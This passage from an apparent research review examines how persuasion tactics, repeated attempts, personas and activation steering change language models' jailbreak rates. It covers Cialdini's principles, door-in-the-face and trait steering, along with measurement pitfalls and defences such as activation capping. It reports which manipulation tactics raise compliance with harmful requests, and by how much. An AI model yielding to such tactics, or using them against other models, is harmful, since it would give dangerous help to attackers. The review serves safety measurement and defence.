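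Judges therefore tend to agree about which models are clearly robust or clearly weak, but not about how to rank models with similar rates. A correlation between attack success rate and a disposition depends on all the models, so in a study of nine, a few swaps in the middle of the ranking could change it noticeably.

### What repeated attempts measure

Many studies count an attack as successful if any one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is:

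1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, and a 98% chance in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% against the same model. The 89% was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% was based on a single response.

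Even plain requests succeed more often when a user repeats them. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model from 2023, granted none of their 50 requests when asked once. When they made each request 100 times, the StrongREJECT-style judge found at least one success for half of the requests. The figure was about 42% in an informal check by hand.

False alarms add up in the same way. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per response and 50 attempts per request, a judge would report success on about 39% of requests even if every attempt had failed. This may explain why, in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on many attempts had the highest success rate against one small model before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

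A stricter rule can reduce this problem. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a success only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict, but did not change the order of the attacks. The rule can be too strict, because a judge that recognises a harmful response 97% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 74% of the time.

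Giving every model the same number of attempts makes comparisons fairer, but the chosen number still affects the result. Suppose that model A has a 10% chance of granting any request on each attempt, while model B always grants one request in ten and never grants the others. With one attempt per request, both have an expected attack success rate of 10%. With ten independent attempts per request, model A's expected rate rises to about 65%, while model B's stays at 10%.

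| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 10% |

The models have the same attack success rate after one attempt but very different rates after 50. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that how much the rate rises with more attempts depends on how the chance of success varies across requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher rate by the fifteenth. A disposition could likewise predict success on the first attempt but not within 50 attempts, so a study should report results for both.

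A model's attack success rate under one version of an attack may understate how much an attacker could obtain by trying several. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that even the most successful version of an attack failed on some requests where other versions worked.

### Rates near 0% and 100%

If an attack fails every time against five models, all five score 0%, even if some were closer to complying than others. Rates near 100% can also hide differences between models. After 1,000 attempts per request, every combination of attack, model and judge that Feng and colleagues tested had a success rate between 72% and 100%, and most were above 90%.

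*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed results for 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with a method from educational testing. In this method, a test question gives the most information about a model that has an even chance of passing it. For questions that are otherwise alike, the information is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of passing. This is 0.25 when the chance is 50% but about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%, so a test would need about 25 times as many questions at those extremes to give the same information.

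A simulation in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows that a test can rank the strongest test-takers less accurately when it is too easy. As the share of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 24.7%, the rank correlation between true and estimated ability among the top fifth of test-takers fell from .55 to .28. A different scoring model did no better, because no analysis can separate test-takers who gave identical answers.

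A weak correlation between a disposition and jailbreak success may mean only that the attacks were too easy or too hard. Researchers can avoid this by using requests and tactics of varying difficulty, chosen by testing them on models outside the study.

### Measuring the outcome in a study of dispositions

A study of susceptibility also needs plain requests as a control, with as many attempts as the attack gets. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, persuasive rewording raised the success rate on Vicuna from 24% to 100%. But the attack could use the best of five responses and the plain request had only one, so some of the increase may come from the extra attempts.

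Subtracting the plain-request rate also removes part of the judge's error. If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the tactic, then:

measured susceptibility = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × true susceptibility

Suppose both models in the earlier example grant 5% of plain requests, so the attack truly adds 15 points. The measured increases would be about 13 and 11 points, so the false gap between the models would shrink from 12 points to about two. Comparing increases works less well for tactics such as translation that change the style of the replies, because they can also change the judge's error rates.

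A useful second control is to test models on harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more of these harmless ones, with correlations of about .7 in size. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse rather than an ability to recognise manipulation.

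Graded scores can separate a vague answer from a detailed one, which a yes-or-no verdict cannot. StrongREJECT gives refusals a score of 0 and rates other answers from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they are:

score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

An answer rated 3 on both gets a score of 0.5. But grading helps only if the judge uses the middle of the scale. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, the average scores were almost the same as the success rates, which suggests that the judge gave nearly every response a very low or very high score.

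Researchers should use several judges to score attack success and check each judge against human labels for every model and tactic. They should not use the same judges to score the disposition, because the two measures could then share the same errors.

One benchmark is not enough either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared three benchmarks of agent safety on the same 18 models and found a median correlation of only .22 between them. Two of the measures had a correlation of −.64 when the study covered seven models, but .02 with all 18. A disposition that predicts results on one benchmark may therefore fail to predict them on another, and with so few models even a strong correlation may be due to chance.

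## Do influence tactics that work on people work on every model?

If an influence tactic raised every model's compliance by the same amount, there would be no difference in susceptibility for dispositions to explain. Two 2026 studies seem to conflict on how much models differ. In one, seven tactics known to work on people raised compliance in three models from three companies. In the other, a single tactic raised compliance in some models and lowered it in others.

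### Seven principles on three models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested Cialdini's seven principles of influence on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. Every request asked for help making a restricted substance. The researchers took substances from official US lists, grouped them by type, tested a request for each one without a tactic, and chose one substance from each of six groups.

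For each principle they wrote a message that used it and a matched control of similar length, tone and context. In the authority pair, for example, the request came from a famous expert in one version and from a stranger in the other. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version:

3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500 = 126,000 conversations

A judge model rated each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. According to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, its ratings correlated at about .73 with those of two human raters who checked 70 conversations. With partial answers counted as compliance, the compliance rate rose from 35.3% with the controls to 51.3% with the tactics. The table's last column gives the share of refusals that the tactic turned into compliance, the alternative measure of susceptibility introduced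 earlier.

| Principle | Control | Tactic | Difference in points | Refusals turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 68% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 29% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 44% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 13% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 20% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 9% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 9% |

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. With 6,000 conversations per combination, a difference of two or three points is enough for significance, so the number of significant results is a poor guide to the size of the effects, which varied a good deal. Knowledge at Wharton's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes one case in which Haiku 4.5's compliance with a request about one substance rose from 6% to 66% when the request came from a relative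 instead of a stranger, nearly three times the average effect of unity. For GPT-5 mini, Jordan quotes a rise from 32.7% to 65.8% under commitment. Given the averages in the table, the other two models must have risen, on average, from about 54% to about 92%.

### How much depends on the wording

Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles, because each effect depends on the wording of the message. They wrote one pair of messages per principle, so they could not separate, for example, the effect of authority in general from the effect of one particular appeal to it.

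Meincke and Shapiro also had to work to find some of the wording. They told Dolan that compliance plummets when newer models detect a tactic, so they had to make the time pressure in the scarcity message less conspicuous. The 21 increases show that each principle has at least one wording that works on all three models, but a typical user's first attempt might do much worse.

Compliance varied widely even among the controls, from 19% with the liking control to 57% with the social proof control, although the models and substances were the same. That 38-point gap is more than twice the average effect of the tactics. One likely reason is that the social proof control already presented the topic as routine.

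The gap was wider still in a pilot study on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that the tactics raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0% over 28,000 conversations. Half the conversations asked the model to insult the user and half asked about a regulated drug. For the drug request, compliance was 0.7% with the control prompt for commitment and 99.9% with the control prompt for liking, so flattery had almost no room to raise compliance and did not raise it. When the researchers added more insults and drugs, commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the others kept changing.

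This report calls a model susceptible if the whole message works better on it than a plain request, but a matched control shows only what one cue adds to the message. In the 2026 study, the closest control to a plain request is the one for commitment, which in the published example consists of the request alone. The models complied with it 47% of the time. Commitment, social proof and scarcity still raised compliance above that baseline, but unity made almost no difference, and the messages that used authority, reciprocity and liking *lowered* it. The stranger in the authority and unity controls may have made the models more cautious. If so, using a famous expert or a relative instead mostly offset caution that the message itself had caused.

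### The choice of borderline requests

Meincke and colleagues chose substances on which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This sensibly avoided rates stuck near 0% or 100%, but it means the average rise of 16 points applies to borderline requests. In a small follow-up to the pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model, the principles raised compliance only about half the time, because the other results were too close to 0% or 100%.

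Borderline requests may be rare. Jordan collected public benchmark prompts that six models had refused, left out the clearly harmful ones, and gave each model its refused prompts four more times. Only 1.9% to 15.0% of these prompts, depending on the model, drew a mixture of answers and refusals. Influence tactics may still work on requests that a model almost always refuses, though. In the pilot, commitment raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with the drug request from 0.7% to 100%.

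### Asking for too much and then for less

Jordan tested what psychologists call the door-in-the-face tactic, which follows a refused large request with a smaller one. In the original 1975 experiment on people, the tactic raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%.

Of the nine models, four became more compliant: Opus 5 (by 36.5 points), Opus 4.5 (25.8), Sonnet 5 (16.7) and Opus 4.8 (13.7). Three became less compliant: Gemini 3.1 Pro (by 23.0 points), Haiku 4.5 (16.0) and GPT-5.6 sol (15.5). The changes for GPT-5 mini (+5.2) and Gemini 3 Flash (−2.2) could easily be due to chance.

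The tactic-by-model interaction, or difference in effect, is largest between Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

interaction = 36.5 − (−23.0) = 59.5 points

The same small request often had opposite effects on the two models. Of the 60 requests, 29 increased compliance in Opus 5 and reduced it in Gemini 3.1 Pro, while only two increased it in both.

Three of Jordan's four conditions came up earlier: the plain request, the request after a harmless question, and the request after a refused larger version of it. In the fourth, the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. The small request then can't be a concession, so this condition shows what an earlier refusal does by itself. The effect of the tactic divides into two parts:

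total effect = effect of any earlier refusal + extra effect of retreating from that refusal

The table gives both parts in percentage points. Jordan repeated the plain and related conditions for this comparison, so the totals differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Any earlier refusal | Retreat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | +16.8 | +21.5 | +38.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | +10.7 | +16.3 | +27.0 |
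| Sonnet 5 | −6.5 | +22.8 | +16.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | +0.3 | +14.7 | +15.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −12.8 | +16.7 | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −11.8 | +8.2 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | −23.8 | +5.8 | −18.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −30.5 | +12.3 | −18.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −25.8 | +0.7 | −25.2 |

The retreat helped on all nine models, and significantly on seven. The models differed more in how they responded after just refusing a request. On Haiku 4.5, an earlier refusal lowered compliance by 30.5 points and the retreat raised it by only 12.3, so the tactic as a whole backfired.

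Opus 5's results are harder to interpret because it fully refused the large request in only 57.5% of these conversations. In many of the others, it supplied part of what the user wanted, and it then granted the smaller request at least 97% of the time. This doesn't account for the whole effect, because the tactic still raised compliance by 27 to 34 points in conversations with a full refusal, depending on how one weights them.

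### Model family or scale?

Jordan concludes that the effect varies with model family, not scale. "Family" can't just mean the company, because the tactic didn't work on Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 but did work on the other four Anthropic models. Haiku is the smallest of the five, so size could still matter within Anthropic's range. At OpenAI and Google, however, the tactic clearly backfired only on the larger model. If scale had a general effect, it would run in the same direction at all three companies.

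The evidence that the effect depends on model family is still thin, because every clear gain comes from one company's models. Jordan used Opus 5 to screen the questions and then measured its baseline again, so lucky screening results can't have produced the gain. But the questions may suit the particular reasons Anthropic's larger models refuse. Questions on the borderline of what Gemini refuses might produce a gain on Gemini, but nobody has tried this yet.

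The questions are also narrow, since all 60 follow one template. When Jordan instead used each model's own borderline refusals from public benchmarks, the tactic produced no significant gain on any of the six models. On Opus 5, compliance fell by 13.3 points, but with only 30 requests the margin of error runs from −33 to +7.

Jordan's explanation is that the benchmark prompts mostly ask for something usable, such as instructions or code, while the 60 questions ask only for a judgement. To test how much this matters, Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of them every time. The kind of request therefore strongly affects whether a model refuses, and may also change how well the tactic works.

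### Do the two studies conflict?

Jordan tested nine models, including all three that Meincke and colleagues tested. On Haiku 4.5, each of the seven principles raised compliance, but door-in-the-face lowered it. On GPT-5 mini, for which both studies used the same version, commitment raised compliance by 33.1 points and door-in-the-face had no clear effect. These results are compatible, because a model can respond to one tactic and resist another. Door-in-the-face worked on four models, none of which Meincke and colleagues tested.

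Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Jordan's unrelated refusal is a kind of matched control, since it keeps the earlier refusal and removes only the concession. Compared with that control, door-in-the-face raised compliance on all nine models, much as the seven principles did in all 21 combinations. Compared with a plain request, compliance rose in some cases and fell in others in both studies. Both sets of results therefore suggest that human social cues often push models in the expected direction, but that the rest of the message or the earlier conversation can outweigh the cue.

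The different requests explain more of the difference in results. Meincke and colleagues asked for usable instructions, and Jordan found no gain from door-in-the-face on such requests, even with Opus 5. The studies also scored responses differently. Meincke and colleagues would count a tactic as a success if it turned refusals into vague, partial answers, while Jordan required two judges to agree that the model had complied.

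Neither study supports a general claim about language models. Meincke and colleagues describe susceptibility to persuasion as a property of the whole class, but their three models are all from the smaller and cheaper end of their makers' ranges. Jordan's results for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 show that a small model can be a poor guide to larger models from the same maker. The large number of conversations doesn't make up for this, or for the requests covering only six substances. Jordan found that running each request ten times instead of once narrowed the margin of error for Opus 5 only from 12.9 points to 8.6, while going from 10 requests to 60 narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7.

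Evidence on other tactics is just as mixed. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested five tactics in simulated emergency consultations. They succeeded between 35.1% and 39.3% of the time, with no significant difference between any two. The study interprets this as a sign that resistance is a general property of a model. But two tactics could have the same average success rate even if one worked only on half the models and the other only on the remaining half.

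*IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested open models in English and several Indian languages and found that appeals to authority and logic worked much better than appeals to what the model supposedly already believed. Attacks succeeded more often in English and Hindi, apparently because the models were more fluent in them. A model, like a person in McGuire's formula, has to take in a message before it can yield to it, so a low success rate may reflect poor understanding.

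Models also differ in how they respond to simple persistence. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports a test in which users kept repeating the same false statement to seven models. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed the statement. The test measured whether models accepted a claim, not whether they granted a request, but a single figure for the effect of repetition on language models seems unlikely to describe both ends of that range.

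### Are models "parahuman"?

Meincke and colleagues call language models *parahuman*, meaning they act in ways that closely mimic human motivation and behaviour. The term doesn't imply that a model feels flattered or obliged.

There is good evidence that tactics known to work on people also affect models. Jordan's results partially support the stronger claim that the same circumstances make a tactic succeed or fail on both. In people, door-in-the-face works only if the second request is a concession from the first, and the concession also helped on all nine models. But people usually respond badly to the tactic only when the opening request is excessive or there is a delay between the requests, and three models responded badly without either condition.

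The tactic also works better on people when the request is for a good cause. Jordan tested whether the cause matters to Haiku 4.5 by making the same requests, without the tactic, for charitable and selfish purposes. The model refused 74.8% of the charitable requests and 76.5% of the selfish ones, a difference well within chance. The cause could still affect how well the tactic works, but a smaller test of that found no clear difference either.

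### Three proposed causes

Models learn to predict text in which people defer to experts, return favours and go easier on members of their own group. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn these responses too. Since companies train on similar kinds of text, this would explain why the same cues have some effect on models from different makers. Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that citing a survey of people makes a model more likely to do something, while citing a survey of AIs has no effect, as one would expect if the model had learned from descriptions of human conformity. In the pilot, however, GPT-4o mini insulted the user slightly more often when told that most other language models had done so (95.8%) than when told that few had (90.4%).

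After models learn from text, people train them further with feedback that rewards replies that seem helpful and polite. This could teach a model to give in to social pressure. It could also explain differences between model families, because companies train on different feedback. But if a learned tendency to please were the main cause, we would expect flattery and favours to be among the most effective tactics, and they had the smallest effects in the 2026 study. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because those effects depend so much on wording.

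Jordan suggests that a model tends to keep to the policy set out in its previous reply. When Opus 5 refused the 60 questions, it cited a lack of knowledge in 53 cases, for instance saying that it would only be guessing. That objection doesn't apply to a request for one modest opinion, so the model can grant it without contradicting itself. When a user asks for a smaller portion of forbidden instructions, the original objection still applies, so the model refuses again. The same idea would explain why commitment, in which the model first grants a related request, had the largest effect of the seven principles.

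*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) supports the distinction between consistency and pleasing the user. It gave eight models moral dilemmas along with an earlier position attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. No model stuck to the user's position more than to its own.

Consistency can't explain why authority and unity worked, because they did so within a single message, with no earlier reply for the model to be consistent with. It also doesn't obviously explain why answering a harmless question made all nine of Jordan's models *less* likely to comply with the next request.

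Some backfires might instead happen because models recognise the tactic, as happens with people. Meincke and colleagues saw models remark on flattery in their reasoning. Jordan found no mention of any tactic in 5,400 replies to door-in-the-face, but a model could notice a tactic without mentioning it in its reply.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

Researchers could test the first two causes by measuring the same tactics on one model at successive stages of training. The effect should be present before feedback training if it comes from human text, and should appear or grow afterwards if it comes from feedback. A model that has learned only to predict text rarely refuses anything, so the test would need to use harmless choices, such as which of two equally good answers to recommend.

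*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports simulations in which AI agents followed harmful requests more often when they had lower status. A company's system prompt can give a model lower status, so researchers should hold status constant when they compare how models respond to authority.

The most informative experiment on consistency would swap refusals between models, inserting Opus 5's refusal into a conversation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as if Gemini had written it, and vice versa. If door-in-the-face then worked on Gemini, the difference between the two models would lie in how they phrase their refusals. Jordan found that this phrasing can vary between models. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals with an offer to do something else, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. If Gemini still became less compliant, the difference would lie in how each model responds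 to a refusal it has already given, which is closer to a disposition.

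## Do personality traits given to a model change how often it is jailbroken?

Models from different companies differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell whether a disposition explains why one is jailbroken more often than another. Researchers can instead give a single model a trait and test whether the same attacks then work more often. They have given models traits by training them further, by describing a personality in the system prompt, and by altering their activations.

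### Extraverted, intuitive and feeling models

In *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the first direct claim that a model's personality traits affect how easily it is jailbroken. They compared 16 versions of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023. Another team had trained each version to show a different type from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people by extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Extraverted, intuitive and feeling versions were easier to jailbreak.

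Three attacks that only send the model messages succeeded 6%, 61% and 80% of the time against the standard chat version of the model. They succeeded more often on extraverted versions than on introverted ones, by 1.46, 10.47 and 15.9 percentage points respectively. The first gap may be small only because the attack is so weak that it leaves little room for a difference.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that extraverts value interaction, intuitive people are open to new ideas, and feeling people are accommodating. But each version of the model also learned from different examples, some of which may have weakened its safety training more than others, whatever personality they conveyed.

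The personality scores were also unreliable, like those from the questionnaires discussed earlier. Zhang and colleagues measured how well a model's answers agreed when they changed the order of the options, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from −0.04 to 0.46 across 11 models, so they averaged 30 runs per model. Even then, few of the trained versions scored as introverted. The extraversion comparison used only versions with clear scores, with roughly equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, so it must rest on few models.

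They also found that eight of 11 models became more extraverted after safety training, which fits poorly with the idea that extraversion itself is a weakness. They changed the traits of three versions by steering, which avoids the problem of different training data, but did not repeat the jailbreaks afterwards.

### Five personas under fixed attacks

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. They changed only the system prompt. Five prompts each described a person high in one of the Big Five traits, and the default condition had no persona.

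The three attacks need different access to the model. One uses only the model's replies to messages, another also uses the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words, and the last requires access to the whole model. For each of 50 harmful requests, Park and colleagues prepared the attack text against the default model and used the same text under every persona. Without an attack, no model granted any of the requests under any persona, so the attack success rate also measures susceptibility.

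In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, the attack succeeded more often with at least one persona than with the default. This is weak evidence that personas make models easier to jailbreak, because it compares the highest of five rates with a single rate. If the rates differed only by chance, the default would be highest one time in six, and at least one persona would beat it in about 17 or 18 combinations. In nine of the 18, the largest increase was only one or two requests out of 50.

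Some changes are far too large to dismiss in this way. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious persona raised the success rate of the attack that sees probabilities by 56 points, from 2% to 58%. On the same model, it made no difference to the full-access attack and hardly any to the message-only attack. (For the latter, the paper's text gives a rise of 4 points, but its detailed results show a fall from 4% to 2%.)

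Personas could also protect a model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the agreeable persona cut the success rate of the full-access attack from 54% to 2%, possibly because attack text tuned to the default model works less well with a different prompt. That mismatch doesn't explain every drop in success rate, though. When Park and colleagues prepared the probability-based attack with the extraverted persona already in place, it succeeded 44% of the time on the same model, compared with 94% by default.

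### Why no trait is simply safe or dangerous

If each trait had a fixed effect on jailbreaks, the success rate would follow a simple sum:

success rate = rate for this model and attack + effect of the persona

The effect could not be exactly the same size everywhere, since rates can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, but it should at least be in the same direction. The table shows how often each persona raised or lowered the rate in Park and colleagues' 21 combinations.

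| Persona | Raised | Lowered | No change | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 13 | 5 | 3 | +3.1 |
| Conscientious | 8 | 8 | 5 | +1.6 |
| Extraverted | 13 | 6 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Agreeable | 6 | 9 | 6 | −4.9 |
| Neurotic | 12 | 5 | 4 | +2.8 |

The conscientious persona raised the jailbreak rate as often as it lowered it. Many of these changes were small, but even among changes of at least ten points, four of the five personas moved the rate in both directions. Only the open persona did not, with three rises of that size and no falls. But all three rises were on Llama 2 models, and with a different set of requests, the open persona cut the rate of Llama-3-8B from 58% to 30%.

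These results give little support to the earlier claim about Myers-Briggs types. The part about intuition fits to some extent, since intuition corresponds roughly to openness. But the extraverted persona had almost no average effect, and the agreeable persona, the closest to the feeling type, lowered the jailbreak rate on average.

Even the 56-point rise depends on what the attacker asks for. Park and colleagues found a similar rise, from 1.5% to 54%, on 520 requests from the same collection. On two other collections, the same attack on the same model never succeeded under any persona. Those tests were scored by checking for stock refusal phrases, a method that tended to count too many successes, so they are unlikely to have missed a large effect.

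A persona can still have a consistent effect on one model under one attack. Park and colleagues rewrote each persona ten times and tested the versions on Llama-2-13B with the probability-based attack. The personas kept the same order, from openness (46.8% average success rate) down to agreeableness (18.4%), and the choice of trait accounted for about 74% of the variation between prompts. But the original agreeable prompt had a success rate of 6%, well below the default of 14%, while its rewritten versions averaged above the default. A researcher who tested only the original wording would have concluded that agreeableness protects this model.

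Personality may not be the main reason for the changes. Park and colleagues also tried the same attack with 15 ordinary roles that users had shared online, such as data analyst and English tutor. On Llama-2-7B, every role raised the success rate, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. The data analyst reached 74%, more than the conscientious persona. On Llama-2-13B, 11 roles raised the rate and three lowered it, and the data analyst's rate was 12%, slightly below the default. The attack's success rate with a role on one model barely predicted its rate with that role on the other (the correlation was −.09), though both models come from the same family.

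### Personas and plain harmful requests

Personas seem to affect models more consistently when harmful requests are made without a jailbreak attack. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave 25 personas to four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and made about 380 plain harmful requests. The personas' rankings correlated at .71 to .96 between models, so a persona that made one model more compliant usually did the same to the others. The table shows the percentage of replies that a judge model marked as unsafe.

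| Persona in the system prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.3 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 47.0 |
| Low agreeableness | 11.3 | 20.8 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| High neuroticism | 31.3 | 23.0 | 31.8 | 33.8 |
| High conscientiousness | 5.4 | 19.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| High agreeableness | 2.7 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 10.3 |

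The attack success rates that Li and colleagues report measure baseline compliance, because the requests used no influence tactic. A persona could change baseline compliance without changing susceptibility to manipulation, which would explain why the ranking of personas is stable in Li and colleagues' tests but not in Park and colleagues' tests.

The studies also disagree on whether personas affect plain requests, as Park and colleagues found a rate of zero throughout. Their personas described only people high in each trait, whereas the most compliant personas in the other study included careless, unkind and psychopathic characters. A model told to be careless may comply because it is acting out a stereotype. Park and colleagues also counted only replies that GPT-4 scored ten, the maximum, whereas the other study used a more lenient judge. Of the replies about violence that this judge marked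 as unsafe, 38% were refusals.

The way a researcher conveys the persona also affects the jailbreak rate. When Li and colleagues added five harmless example exchanges in character, the average rate fell from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma but only slightly on the two Qwen models. The examples themselves may lower the risk, since harmless examples without a persona brought Llama's rate slightly below its usual level.

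### The refusal-related axis

Park and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the model between attacks that succeed and attacks that fail. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues had reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. To find a related direction in Llama-2-13B, Park and colleagues took these steps:

1. They ran the probability-based attack with 50 requests under the default and the five personas, which gave 300 examples.
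2. For each example, they recorded the activations at the last piece of the input, just before the model began its reply.
3. They labelled each example as a success or a failure.
4. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method that gives each activation a weight and predicts the chance of success from the weighted sum:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score), where score = weighted sum of activations + constant

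The weights define the refusal-related axis, and an example's score on that axis is its weighted sum. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of success, and a score of 2 means about 88%.

Position on the axis predicted whether an individual attack succeeded. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attack, the successful one scored higher on the axis about 97% of the time. The average position under each persona also correlated strongly with the attack success rate under that persona (*r* = .94).

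These figures overstate how well the method works, because Park and colleagues fitted the axis to the same outcomes it then predicted. They tested it on examples left out of the fitting, but the same 50 requests appear under every persona, so the regression may partly have learned which requests tend to succeed. In a harder test on the 15 ordinary roles, an axis fitted only to the default and the Big Five personas still ranked a successful attack above a failed one 89% of the time. The correlation between a role's average position on the axis and its success rate was .61, so position accounted for roughly 37% of the variation in success rate between new roles.

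Park and colleagues don't claim that position on the axis causes a jailbreak to succeed. A model that is about to comply may have distinctive activations whatever the reason, so the activations could predict compliance without causing it. To test whether they do cause it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Keeping a model near its default character

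*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes such an intervention on three larger open models, with 27 to 70 billion weights. The researchers had each model play 275 characters, then computed the axis in the same way as a persona vector:

Assistant Axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations when playing characters

This axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual character towards another, rather than any one personality trait. Unlike the refusal-related axis, it is defined without using jailbreak outcomes, so it could turn out to be unrelated to them.

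Attacks that told the model to play a character likely to grant harmful requests produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis made harmful replies much less common. The steered models mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, rather than refusing. Steering in the opposite direction raised the rate of harmful replies only slightly.

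Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so the researchers also developed *activation capping*, which acts only when the model drifts too far from the assistant. For an axis of length one, the rule is:

new activations = old activations − axis × min(position − threshold, 0)

Suppose the threshold is 5. At position 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. At position 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds two units along the axis and brings the position back to 5.

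The study gives capping results for two models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In these, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers picked the setting with the best results from many, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic. After a 60% cut, an attack that had succeeded 80% of the time would still succeed 32% of the time. The attacks worked by changing the model's character, so the experiment doesn't show that capping would help against other kinds.

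A model that leaves the assistant character can give harmful replies, but it doesn't always do so. In another test, the researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request in the next turn. The model's position on the axis after the first turn correlated with how often it then gave harmful replies (absolute correlation of .39 to .52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful replies.

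### Changing single traits inside the model

When Li and colleagues steered models towards single traits instead, the results often contradicted those from system prompts. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to 3.7% of requests when a system prompt gave it a persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness, but to 81.8% when steering produced that persona. The table shows this model's rates for single traits, compared with 3.3% under a neutral prompt.

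| Trait | Steered towards more of it | Steered towards less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | 8.7% | 62.5% |

Steering four of the traits in either direction made the model far more compliant. Steering seems to disrupt this model's refusals almost regardless of the trait, so the 81.8% is weak evidence that conscientious, agreeable models are dangerous. The direction still mattered somewhat. Li and colleagues found that the conscientiousness vector pointed partly away from the model's refusal direction, and that neuroticism was the only trait whose vector pointed slightly towards it, which fits the low rate when they steered towards neuroticism.

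The pattern did not appear in every model. On Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, steering toward any of the personas made little difference. But Li and colleagues matched the strength of steering to that of the system prompts only on Llama, and the same setting may have been too weak for the other models. With stronger steering, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before it answers was jailbroken 60% of the time with the conscientious and agreeable persona, compared with 28.8% in the neutral condition.

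Training experiments also cast doubt on the importance of the trait itself. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 66 personality-questionnaire statements, none of which mentioned harmful requests. The model learned to disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while an algorithm altered its activations to push it towards agreeing. Afterwards, plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack almost never succeeded. The same training lowered success rates on two other models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

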